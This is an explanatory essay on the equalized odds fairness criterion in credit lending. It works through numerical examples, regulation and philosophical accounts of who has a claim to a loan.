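# What equalized odds assumes about who has a claim to a loan

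## Equalized odds in a lending decision

Equalized odds is a fairness test for automated decisions about people. Applied to a lender, it compares groups of applicants defined by race, sex or another socially important trait. The lender passes if it approves would-be repayers at the same rate in every group, and would-be defaulters at the same rate in every group. The rate for repayers can differ from the rate for defaulters, and normally does. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the test and tried it on American credit scores. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have relied on it ever since.

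### From a score to a yes or no

A lender cannot know in advance who will repay, so it estimates. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), by the American nonprofit FinRegLab, lists the usual factors: whether applicants have paid existing debts on time, how much of their available credit they use, how long their credit history is, what types of accounts they have and how many are new. A statistical model fitted to past borrowers' records turns these factors into a score. The two best-known American scores, FICO and VantageScore, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk.

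The score only ranks people, so the lender has to choose a cutoff to decide whom to approve. In FinRegLab's illustration, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600, and looks more closely at the applicants in between.

Much of the choice of cutoff is arithmetic about money. Suppose the lender gains $g$ when a borrower repays and loses $l$ when a borrower defaults. Lending to someone whose chance of repayment is $p$ pays off on average when $pg > (1-p)l$, which rearranges to

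$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

A lender that loses $82 on a default for every $18 it gains on a repayment breaks even when the chance of repayment is 82%. Its approval cutoff also depends on its appetite for risk, the design of the product, market conditions and the demands of supervisors, according to *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026). Approval rates change with the cutoff, so the same scores can satisfy equalized odds at one cutoff and fail it at another.

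Wherever the lender puts the cutoff, it will refuse some people who would have repaid and approve some who go on to default. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get one. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates.

### What a group fairness test compares

A group fairness test checks whether unavoidable mistakes fall more heavily on one group. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) breaks every such test into a choice of which groups to compare, which members of each group to include, and what should be equal between them. An auditor comparing women with men gets a different test depending on whether she includes all applicants, only those who would repay, or only those the lender approved.

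Some notation makes the differences exact. Write $A$ for the trait that sorts people into groups, $Y$ for repayment ($Y=1$ if the applicant would repay, $Y=0$ if not) and $D$ for the decision ($D=1$ if the lender grants the loan). A lender satisfies equalized odds when

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$$

takes the same value in every group $a$, both for $y=1$ and for $y=0$. The expression is the probability of getting a loan among the members of group $a$ whose repayment outcome is $y$. With $y=1$ it is the group's true positive rate, and with $y=0$ its false positive rate. Put another way, once you know whether a person would repay, learning the person's group tells you nothing more about the chance of approval. Many writers use the name "separation" for the same condition, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives two more, "conditional procedure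 accuracy equality" and "disparate mistreatment".

The main rivals are these:

- Statistical parity: every group has the same approval rate.
- Equality of opportunity, in its machine-learning sense: every group has the same true positive rate, whatever happens to would-be defaulters.
- Predictive parity: approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group.

Any test that conditions on repayment requires knowing whether each applicant repays, but a lender learns this only by lending to them. For a refused applicant, $Y$ is whether they would have repaid, so whoever runs the test has to estimate it or find a substitute.

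### A lender that passes

Suppose for now that we can see everyone's outcome. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would default. Group B also has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay and 50 would default. In each group, the lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be repayers | 80 | 50 |
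| Loans to would-be repayers | 64 | 40 |
| Would-be defaulters | 20 | 50 |
| Loans to would-be defaulters | 4 | 10 |
| Total loans | 68 | 50 |
| Share of loans that borrowers repay | 94% | 80% |
| Refused applicants | 32 | 50 |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 50% | 20% |

The lender satisfies equalized odds exactly, and therefore equality of opportunity. It fails statistical parity because it approves 68 applicants in group A and 50 in group B. It also fails predictive parity because 94% of borrowers in group A repay, compared with 80% in group B. Because the groups have different base rates (the share of applicants who would repay), a lender that approves some repayers and some defaulters cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

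The figures lower down in the table differ because group B has a much higher proportion of defaulters among its applicants. The lender approves four in five repayers and one in five defaulters in both groups, so a larger share of group B's borrowers default. Half of the refused applicants in group A would have repaid, compared with only one in five in group B.

### The case that Hardt, Price and Srebro made

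Hardt and colleagues made two objections to statistical parity, which was the obvious alternative to equalized odds in 2016. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving good borrowers in one group and nearly random people in another, as long as the approval rates match. They thought this could easily happen by accident when a lender has little data on one group. Second, statistical parity can rule out even a perfect prediction. If the lender in the example predicted repayment perfectly, it would approve 80 people in group A and 50 in group B, which violates statistical parity. It would satisfy equalized odds, because both groups would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

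They also made an argument about incentives, which seems to me the more interesting part of the case.

When a model predicts poorly for a small group, a lender that only maximises profit may not find it worth the money to improve the predictions, and members of the group who would repay are refused loans as a result. Equalized odds shifts the burden of the poor predictions to the lender, which, unlike the borrowers, can buy better data.

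The test also needs only three facts about each person: the group, the decision and the outcome. An outsider can therefore run it on a secret scoring formula. But using so few facts limits what the test can show. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics. The score uses group membership itself in one case, and only something like income, which predicts repayment directly, in the other. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but no test that uses only those three facts can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues concluded that the test cannot prove a lender fair or unfair, and offered it as a way to find problems that deserve a closer look.

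### Adjusting a score to meet the test

Their method leaves the model alone and changes what the lender does with its output. Suppose the lender in the example started with a model that worked better for group A, approving 90% of its would-be repayers and 10% of its would-be defaulters, against 80% and 20% in group B. The lender can pass by adding a lottery in group A. It refuses, at random, one in eight of the people the model would approve, and approves one in eight of the people the model would refuse. The new true positive rate is

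$$0.9 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.8,$$

and the new false positive rate is

$$0.1 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.2.$$

Those are group B's rates. In general, the lender chooses four numbers, an approval probability for each combination of group and model prediction. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding the choice that costs the lender least is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

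With a score from 300 to 850 instead of a yes or no, a lender can set a different cutoff for each group. One cutoff per group is enough for equality of opportunity, which requires matching only one rate across groups. Equalized odds requires matching two, and a single cutoff per group will not usually match both. Hardt and colleagues therefore gave each group two cutoffs. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for the people in between.

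"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" applies equalized odds to 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and black. Because refused applicants have no repayment record for the loan they were denied, the paper counts a person as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. This gives nearly everyone an outcome, but it doesn't measure repayment of the loan in question. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, about 18% of people defaulted on some account, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was around 2%. The paper uses the higher figure because it makes the differences between the tests easier to see, so its profit numbers are best read as an illustration.

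With a break-even repayment rate of 82%, the policies compared as follows.

| Lender's policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Best cutoff for each group, no fairness constraint | 100% |
| One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify under the single cutoff than white or Asian people. Statistical parity reversed the pattern. The scores also predicted default most accurately for white people. Equalized odds requires the lender to treat every group as inaccurately as the one it predicts worst, so it costs the lender much more than equality of opportunity here. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people in all four groups who would have repaid.

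### Who uses the test on credit models

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) counts equalized odds among the most used and cited measures of whether a model is equally accurate across racial groups, but says the housing sector usually uses other measures, such as statistical parity. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) measured the difference in true positive rates, one of the two gaps that equalized odds tests for, on 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. A simple model with no sensitive traits among its inputs still produced a true positive rate 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalized group. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes how a passing result can mislead. Some lenders combine a readable scorecard with an opaque machine-learning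 model. Such a lender can satisfy equalized odds overall while sending a disproportionate share of one group to the opaque model, where applicants get weaker explanations for a refusal.

Lenders mostly seem to use measures other than equalized odds. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American financial institutions check their models for discrimination. The measures interviewees mentioned were adverse impact ratios (one group's approval rate divided by another's), standardized mean differences (the gap between two groups' averages, scaled by how much individuals vary) and marginal effects. One lawyer's institution compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's historical rates, and treated the model as low-risk if it did not widen the gap.

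A lender can satisfy equalized odds exactly and still have a low adverse impact ratio. In the two-group example the ratio is 50/68, or 74%, which falls short of the "80% rule" from employment cases. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) connects the ratio with that rule. It also reports that higher courts generally expect a comparison of *qualified* applicants, which is closer to equality of opportunity. But a court judges qualification from what the lender could know at the time, whereas $Y$ is what happens afterwards.

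Black and colleagues' interviewees said regulators had never prescribed a metric. Many lenders also believe the law bars them from using race at all when they build a model, even to reduce a disparity. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading, but a lender that holds it is unlikely to adopt separate cutoffs for each race, which the 2016 adjustment involves.

Federal pressure to test has since weakened. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule dropping disparate impact from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). Disparate impact is the doctrine that a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. The rule took effect on 21 July, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree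 with the bureau (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). A lawyer told the trade magazine Bank Director that banks are generally keeping their fair-lending policies because some states will continue enforcement and the administration will one day change.

IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will cover credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and that since July 2026 lenders may process sensitive personal data where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The professional association Isaca is urging banks to start checking now whether their models rate demographic groups differently. Its advice leaves open the hard question of which test to use, since equalized odds, statistical parity and predictive parity are all ways of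 checking.

The lender turned down ten applicants in group B who would have repaid. Under equalized odds, their counterparts are the 80 applicants in group A who would have repaid. The lender refused one in five of those too, so by that comparison group B has no complaint. Under statistical parity, their counterparts are all 100 applicants in group A, and group B did worse. Predictive parity leaves the ten out because it covers only people who got loans. Choosing one of these tests therefore means taking a view on which people the ten should be treated like. Choosing equalized odds leaves open why that should depend on whether they would repay.

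## How equalized odds assigns claims

Whether the ten refused repayers in group B have a complaint depends on who else had an equally good claim to a loan and how often those people got one. Philosophers have a fairly precise account of what a claim is, much of which goes back to John Broome's 1990 essay "Fairness".

### Claims and their strength

Someone has a claim to a loan when the bank owes them a duty to lend. A baker would have a claim if the bank had promised her the money. The bank may have other reasons to lend to her, such as the good rate of interest she will pay or the town's shortage of bakeries. If it ignores those reasons, it may be making a mistake, but it does not wrong her.

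Broome held that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the principle with two cases. In the first, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio and has only 40 left. The two claims differ in amount but are equally strong, since Romeo has as much reason to repay one man as the other. He should therefore pay each man half of what he owes him, which is 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. In the second, Anna worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta worked three. The project is worth 20, and each has a claim to a share of it. Beta's claim is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15.

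Claims are usually based on desert, need or right. Abram has a right to his money because Romeo borrowed it, and Beta deserves more than Anna because she did more of the work. A patient may have a claim to treatment simply because she needs it. Broome's principle works with any of these grounds, so two people can accept it and still disagree about who has a claim to a loan.

The principle is also strictly comparative. If Romeo paid Abram 5 and Benvolio 15 and kept the rest, he would wrong both of them, but on Broome's account he would not treat them unfairly, because each would get the same fraction of what he was owed. Piller (2017), in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes Broome saying that candidates with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly even if none of them gets anything. Wintein and Heilmann disagree, and add an "absolute" side to fairness that requires Romeo to pay out all he has.

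Lenders usually approve or deny a loan application rather than grant part of it. For goods that can't be divided, Broome proposed a lottery in which each person's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of their claim. Distributing chances instead of shares brings the idea much closer to approval rates, though philosophers dispute whether a group's approval rate is the kind of chance Broome had in mind.

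### Equal claims, equal prospects

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, turned the idea of equal claims into a condition that one can check with data. Their principle uses three quantities. $U$ is the benefit or harm that a decision brings a person. $G$ is the person's group, which has to be one that matters in social life, such as race or sex, and must not itself be a reason for anyone to get more. $J$ is whatever does justify one person's getting more than another. Loi and colleagues call $J$ the justifier. Other writers call it the claim differentiator, which is the clearer name. It is a placeholder that could be need, desert or responsibility, depending on one's view of justice. A decision rule satisfies the principle when

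$$E(U \mid G=g, J=j) = E(U \mid G=g', J=j)$$

for every pair of groups $g$ and $g'$ and every value $j$. In words, people who are equal in the justifying feature must have equal prospects whatever their group. Expected benefit may rise and fall with $J$. Once $J$ is fixed, it may not vary with $G$.

Loi and colleagues designed the principle for procedures that aim at a just outcome and sometimes miss it, as a criminal trial does. They hold that every miss is unjust to somebody, but that a procedure that misses is not always unfair. If a court acquitted innocent people born on odd dates more often than innocent people born on even dates, the innocent people it convicted would suffer an injustice, but the court would not be unfair on that account, because being born on an odd or even date doesn't affect anyone's social life. If the court instead convicted 30% of innocent black defendants and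 20% of innocent white ones, Loi and colleagues think that most people would find this unfair, even after learning that the cause was something else that reliably goes along with race. They offer little argument beyond this intuition and the way the principle fits their judgements about other cases, so they give a reader who doesn't share the intuition little reason to accept the principle.

The principle produces different fairness tests depending on what $J$ and $U$ stand for. Loi and colleagues borrow an example about exam grades. A teacher marks 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students, and gives an A to 3 of the Buddhists and 300 of the Muslims. In both groups, two thirds of the As go to papers that deserve an A and two thirds of the Bs go to papers that deserve a B, so the teacher satisfies predictive parity. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A papers got an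 A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who did. Suppose a student's claim to an A comes from having written an A paper, and the benefit is the grade. Then $J$ is the true quality of the paper, $U$ is the teacher's decision, and the principle becomes equalized odds, which the teacher fails badly.

Swapping the two substitutions, so that the claim comes from the decision and the benefit from the outcome, gives a different test. Suppose a company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and recommends the race only to people who are unlikely to crash fatally. Suppose also that drivers have a claim to survive if the company told them to go ahead, and no such claim if it warned them off. Recommended drivers must then survive at the same rate in every group, which is predictive parity. The full principle also requires equal survival rates across groups among the drivers the company warned off. Loi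 and colleagues admit that they had to choose a somewhat unusual moral theory to get this result.

Loi and colleagues' closest case to lending is a city that gives out cash to keep children in school, based on a prediction of which children will drop out. They suppose that a child has a claim to the cash if she would otherwise leave school early, and equalized odds follows. Children who would leave must have the same chance of getting the money whatever their race, and so must children who would stay anyway, who get it only when the model makes a mistake. If black children are more likely to leave school, the white children who receive cash will on average need it less than the black children who do, and the black children whom the city passes over will on average need it more than the white children it passes over, which looks like favouritism towards white children. The same arithmetic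 explains why 94% of group A's borrowers repaid and only 80% of group B's. Loi and colleagues accept the result because they think any choice between the two tests will have some consequence that looks wrong.

### From four utilities to two approval rates

In the cash example, each payment is worth the same to every child. But a loan is worth more to someone who repays it than to someone it ruins. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by giving each combination of decision and outcome its own utility weight $w_{dy}$, where $d$ is the decision and $y$ is whether the applicant would repay.

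| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Lender grants the loan | $w_{11}$ | $w_{10}$ |
| Lender refuses | $w_{01}$ | $w_{00}$ |

An applicant with decision $d$ and outcome $y$ then has the utility

$$u = w_{11}dy + w_{10}d(1-y) + w_{01}(1-d)y + w_{00}(1-d)(1-y).$$

The formula looks heavier than it is, because for any one person three of the four terms are zero.

Take the would-be repayers first. Setting $y=1$ removes the second and fourth terms, and what is left rearranges to

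$$u = w_{01} + (w_{11}-w_{01})\,d.$$

Everyone in this class starts from the value of being refused, and a loan adds the difference. To get the expected utility of the would-be repayers in group $a$, replace $d$ with its average among them, which is the group's true positive rate:

$$E(U \mid Y=1, A=a) = w_{01} + (w_{11}-w_{01})\,\text{TPR}_a.$$

The same steps with $y=0$ give the expected utility of the would-be defaulters, with the false positive rate in place of the true positive rate:

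$$E(U \mid Y=0, A=a) = w_{00} + (w_{10}-w_{00})\,\text{FPR}_a.$$

Now require that would-be repayers have the same expected utility in groups A and B:

$$w_{01} + (w_{11}-w_{01})\,\text{TPR}_A = w_{01} + (w_{11}-w_{01})\,\text{TPR}_B.$$

If the weights are the same in both groups, $w_{01}$ cancels. If a loan also makes some difference to would-be repayers, so that $w_{11} \neq w_{01}$, dividing by $w_{11} - w_{01}$ reduces the equation to $\text{TPR}_A = \text{TPR}_B$. The defaulters' equation reduces in the same way to $\text{FPR}_A = \text{FPR}_B$ if $w_{10} \neq w_{00}$. Every step is reversible, so under these conditions equal expected utility within each outcome class is equivalent to equalized odds.

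The lender in the example approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. Suppose, for illustration, that a loan has a utility of 10 for a would-be repayer and −4 for a would-be defaulter, and that refusal has a utility of 0 for both. In each group, the expected utility is then 8 for a would-be repayer and −0.8 for a would-be defaulter.

The choice of 10 and −4 did not affect whether the groups came out equal. Loi and colleagues had tied equalized odds to cases where the benefit is the decision itself, but Baumann and colleagues show that it fits a much wider range of cases. Even the sign of the defaulters' weight doesn't matter, because equal false positive rates spread the effect of loans on people who cannot repay them equally between the groups, whether that effect is a harm or a benefit.

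Averaged over whole groups, however, an applicant in group A can expect 6.24 with these weights, and an applicant in group B only 3.6. If equalized odds is a complete account of what applicants are owed, this gap is no grounds for complaint against the lender, because it comes entirely from group B having more would-be defaulters.

The weights do matter when a lender narrowly misses the target, as real lenders will. Baumann and colleagues show that the gap in expected utility between two groups of repayers equals the gap in their true positive rates multiplied by $|w_{11}-w_{01}|$. With the invented numbers, a gap of five percentage points leaves the worse-treated repayers 0.5 worse off on average, while the same gap in false positive rates makes a difference of 0.2 among defaulters. An auditor who accepts small deviations and treats the two rates alike has in effect decided that a loan matters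 equally to repayers and defaulters.

### When a condition fails

Suppose a loan is worth 10 to a would-be repayer in group A but only 8 to one in group B, perhaps because the lender charges group B more interest. Approving 80% of repayers in both groups gives them expected utilities of 8 and 6.4. To make these equal without changing group A's approval rate, the lender would have to approve every would-be repayer in group B. It would then fail equalized odds because repayers in the two groups would have different approval rates, even though those rates give people with equal claims equal expected utility.

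Refusal can cause the same problem. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to repayers in both groups, but refused applicants in group A can borrow from relatives at no cost, while those in group B turn to a payday lender at a cost of 5. At an 80% approval rate, group A's repayers expect 8 and group B's expect 7. Group B would need an approval rate of about 87% to expect 8 as well.

The equivalence also fails if one class doesn't care about the decision. If $w_{10} = w_{00}$, a would-be defaulter is as well off with the loan as without it, and the false positive rate drops out of the equation. A lender could approve 20% of would-be defaulters in group A and 60% in group B without making any of them better or worse off. Only the true positive rates would still have to match, which is equality of opportunity. Baumann and Heitz (2022) point this out in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*.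 They also describe a second way to arrive at the same test, which is to hold that inequality among would-be defaulters is not a matter of fairness, even if they care a great deal about the decision.

Evidence about borrowers could support the first route by showing that defaulters are indifferent, but it would not settle the second, which is a moral judgement. Baumann and colleagues explain that, for a bank, this judgement means that only people who would repay have a legitimate claim to a loan, and that the bank need not consider what happens to the rest. They think there are good reasons to dispute the judgement, one being that a loan may not be purely a benefit to someone who cannot repay it.

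If repayment makes no difference to anyone's claim to a loan, there is no claim differentiator, and the comparison is between whole groups. If a loan is also worth the same to repayers and defaulters, the resulting test is statistical parity. If its value differs between them, the resulting test has no standard name, and statistical parity can do harm.

Baumann and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that cures everyone but gives some patients severe side effects. They score a year without cancer or side effects as 0, a year with untreated cancer as −0.4 and a year with the side effects as −0.8. On these numbers, a patient should want the drug only if the chance of avoiding side effects is at least 50%, and the hospital treats exactly those patients. Patients in the minority group are more likely to suffer side effects, so a smaller share of them get the drug. To equalize treatment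 rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients who can expect to do worse with the drug, turn away majority patients who can expect to do better with it, or both.

The remaining condition is equality itself. Baumann and colleagues list alternative patterns of justice. Under maximin, which they trace to the philosopher John Rawls, the lender must make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Under a sufficiency rule, every group must reach some minimum. The earlier lottery lowered the approval rate for group A's repayers from 90% to 80%, to match group B's. With the invented weights, the average benefit to group A's repayers falls from 9 to 8, while group B's stays at 8. An egalitarian has a reason to run that lottery because it makes the groups equal, but a follower of maximin has none because it doesn't help group B.

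### Repayment as what a person deserves

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, had already reached equalized odds in a different way, starting from how economists model equality of opportunity. In these models, a person's position in life depends partly on circumstances, for which nobody should hold them responsible, and partly on "effort", which covers everything for which people can fairly be held responsible. Opportunity is equal when people who have made the same effort face the same distribution of outcomes, whatever their circumstances.

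To apply this to an algorithm, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as what the person receives minus what the person deserves. They get equalized odds by setting what an applicant deserves equal to the repayment outcome $Y$, so a would-be repayer deserves 1 and a would-be defaulter deserves 0. They set what the applicant receives equal to the decision $D$, which makes the advantage $D - Y$.

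| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Lender grants the loan | 0 | +1 |
| Lender refuses | −1 | 0 |

A would-be repayer who gets a loan has an advantage of 0, because she received exactly what she deserved. If the lender refuses her, her advantage is −1. A would-be defaulter who gets a loan has an undeserved gain. A lender with perfect foresight would give no one an advantage or disadvantage, so fairness depends on how the lender's mistakes, both favorable and unfavorable, are distributed. Advantage among would-be repayers has the same distribution in two groups exactly when the lender refuses the same share of each group's would-be repayers. The same argument applies to would-be defaulters, and the two conditions together are equalized odds.

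This table uses one possible set of values for the four weights, $w_{11}=0$, $w_{01}=-1$, $w_{10}=1$ and $w_{00}=0$. Baumann and Heitz explain that subtracting desert doesn't change who passes, because everyone in an outcome class deserves the same amount and the subtraction therefore takes the same constant from every group.

The accounts disagree about which group is wronged when a lender violates equalized odds. Suppose a lender approves 20% of would-be defaulters in group A and 40% in group B. Under Heidari and colleagues' account, group A is wronged because group B's defaulters have received more than their share of windfalls. But if a loan to a defaulter is worth −4, the lender has wronged group B by exposing twice as large a share of its defaulters to harm. An auditor can detect the violation from the approval rates alone, but needs to know something about how loans affect people who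 default before deciding which group to compensate.

Heidari and colleagues caution that using the test they derived means accepting that everybody with the same outcome deserves the same. They want anyone who uses it to examine that view first, since outcomes may reflect past injustice.

### The four assumptions

Someone who defends equalized odds as an account of what a lender owes its applicants needs four assumptions:

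1. People with the same repayment outcome have equal claims.
2. A difference in repayment outcome may justify a difference in treatment.
3. A loan is worth the same in every group.
4. Equality between groups is the right pattern of justice.

The first two assumptions both come from using repayment to distinguish applicants' claims, but a person can hold either without the other. Someone who thinks every applicant has an equal claim accepts the first, that applicants with the same repayment outcome have equal claims, but rejects the second, that repayers and defaulters have different claims. Someone who thinks both repayment and need matter accepts the second but rejects the first, because two applicants who would repay may differ in how badly they need the money.

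The economic models that Heidari and colleagues used include an alternative to the first assumption. Heidari and colleagues describe four job applicants whose "effort" is their years of education. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If equal years count as equal effort, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. The economist John Roemer proposed comparing people by their rank within their own group instead, on the grounds that nobody is responsible for the group's whole distribution. Alice is the most educated woman and Ben the most educated man, so by Roemer's measure those two should have the same prospects. Equalized odds takes the first approach and compares would-be repayers with each other, however hard it was for members of one group to become would-be repayers.

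The literature gives limited support for applying the first assumption to loans. Baumann and Heitz use a bank as their example, but say only that one *could argue* that an applicant's claim depends on whether she would repay.

The third assumption covers the value of both a loan and a refusal, as the payday lender example showed. Under this assumption, a loan can be worth more to repayers than to defaulters. Individuals may also differ, as long as the average repayer fares the same in each group and so does the average defaulter. The model with four weights leaves out individual differences, but Baumann and colleagues note that one could replace it with more complicated utility functions.

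The fourth assumption is easy to overlook because every standard group test shares it. Statistical parity and predictive parity, for example, also require some quantity to be equal across groups. Someone who rejects the first assumption can often switch to another standard test, but none of these tests would suit someone who rejects the fourth.

A person can run the test without believing all four assumptions. Hardt and colleagues offered it as a way to find problems, and their argument about incentives, that a lender should bear the cost of its own poor predictions, doesn't depend on a theory of claims. A bank can likewise use the test to flag possible problems. Somebody relies on the assumptions when they conclude from the result that the bank has or hasn't treated its applicants fairly.

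### The reversed lender

To see why the second assumption includes the word "may", suppose a lender approves 20% of would-be repayers and 80% of would-be defaulters in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to would-be repayers | 16 of 80 | 10 of 50 |
| Loans to would-be defaulters | 16 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
| Share of loans that borrowers repay | 50% | 20% |

This lender satisfies equalized odds because its true positive rate is 20% in each group and its false positive rate is 80% in each group. A lender that tosses a coin for every applicant also satisfies it, as does one that refuses everybody. Every equation in the derivation compared repayers with repayers or defaulters with defaulters, so equalized odds does not imply that repayers have the stronger claim to a loan. It is also compatible with defaulters having the stronger claim, and with the two claims being equally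 strong.

Broome's principle requires more than equalized odds does. If would-be repayers had claims four times as strong as those of would-be defaulters, his lottery would give the repayers four times the chance of a loan. Approving 80% of would-be repayers and 20% of would-be defaulters would fit, and so would approving 40% and 10%, but approving 90% and 10% would not. A lender that used any one of these pairs in every group would pass equalized odds. So equalized odds requires equal chances for equal claims, as Broome does, but doesn't require chances to be proportional to the strength of claims.

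Real lenders avoid the reversed policy mostly because it loses money. If the lender earns $18 on each repaid loan and loses $82 on each default, the policy loses $4,124 on these 200 applicants. There is also a moral objection, but in the scheme of Loi and colleagues it concerns justice rather than fairness between groups. They propose their principle as a necessary condition of fairness, leaving room for others, and note that a lottery satisfies it while typically producing many unjust outcomes. If justice means lending to those who would repay, the reversed lender treats the groups fairly but gets the outcome wrong for 80% of its applicants. A test that rules out this lender needs another condition, such as requiring the true positive rate to exceed the false positive rate in every group.

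That condition would encode the common view that a person who will repay has a claim to a loan and a person who won't has none. But this view makes the defaulters' half of equalized odds harder to explain. If would-be defaulters have no claim, the lender owes none of them a loan, and it isn't obvious why it should matter that group A's defaulters get loans by mistake more often than group B's. One could reply that defaulters have a weaker claim, or that they have a claim not to be harmed, which a bad loan might violate. Heidari and colleagues and Loi and colleagues instead hold that a windfall nobody deserves should still not go more often to one race than to another. Their view is about how to distribute luck between groups, which goes beyond satisfying anyone's claim to a loan.

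## The assumption that people with the same repayment outcome have equal claims

Equalized odds treats everyone who would repay a loan as having an equal claim to it. Suppose a nurse with twenty years of punctual payments and a taxi driver who went bankrupt three years ago apply for the same loan. Based on their records, the nurse has a 95% chance of repaying and the driver a 60% chance. Both would in fact repay. Under the first of the four assumptions, they have equal claims.

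The argument for this runs in three steps:

1. What qualifies a person for a loan is that they would repay it.
2. Two people who would both repay are therefore equally qualified.
3. A lender owes equally qualified people equal chances of a loan.

The second step works only if nothing besides repayment counts. The third is close to Broome's lottery. Equalized odds applies the conclusion only to group averages, so the nurse may still do better than the driver as long as the averages match. Most of the dispute is about the first step. Its critics mostly agree that repayment matters, but they think a lender should base its decision on how likely repayment is.

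### Claims that follow risk

When the lender decides, it doesn't know that the nurse and the driver would both repay, only that the nurse has a 95% chance of repaying and the driver a 60% chance. On the rival view, an applicant's claim depends on that chance, so the nurse has a stronger claim than the driver, and the driver has the same claim as anyone else with a 60% chance, whether or not the nurse or the driver later repays.

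Heidari and colleagues illustrate the idea with drunk driving. The law holds drivers equally accountable if they are equally likely to cause an accident, even though only some of them will crash and luck decides which ones. Similarly, two borrowers who each have a 90% chance of repaying have equal claims to a loan when they apply, even if one later keeps her job and repays while the other defaults because their employer goes out of business.

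The analogy has limits. Many legal systems punish a drunk driver who kills someone far more severely than one who gets home safely, so outcomes matter to some extent in law too. A drunk driver also chose to drink, whereas a borrower may look risky only because she is young and has a short credit history.

If an applicant's claim to a loan depends on their chance of repaying, the lender should treat people with the same chance alike. It can do this by estimating each applicant's chance and applying one cutoff to everybody, provided that the scores match actual repayment rates in every group. For example, nine in ten applicants with a score of 90% must repay in both group A and group B. This condition is called calibration. Predictive parity is a rougher version that only requires the approved applicants, taken together, to repay at the same rate in each group.

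Heidari and colleagues derive predictive parity by treating the prediction as what a person deserves and the outcome as what the person receives, a swap that Loi and colleagues also use. They admit that it may sound odd to let a model's prediction determine what someone deserves, since a new model could change it. Their best example is an online course with a hard oral exam, where a student who fails must wait a year to try again. A model predicts from each student's work whether she would pass, and she uses the prediction to decide when to take the exam. Students with a "pass" prediction should then pass at the same rate whatever their race.

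*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) describes a public dispute between the two views over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news site ProPublica compared defendants with the same outcome and found that the program wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

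### Why a lender cannot pass both tests

The two-group lender met equalized odds and still failed predictive parity. Some algebra shows that it had to.

Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $t$ its true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate. Repayers with a loan make up a share $tb$ of the group's applicants, and defaulters with a loan make up a share $f(1-b)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an approved applicant repays:

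$$\frac{tb}{f(1-b)} = \frac{t}{f}\times\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

Equalized odds requires $t$ and $f$ to be the same in both groups, so $t/f$ is also the same, here 0.8/0.2 = 4. The remaining factor depends only on the base rate, and is 80/20 = 4 in group A and 50/50 = 1 in group B. Approved applicants therefore repay at odds of 16 to 1 in group A and 4 to 1 in group B, which correspond to the 94% and 80% repayment rates in the earlier table.

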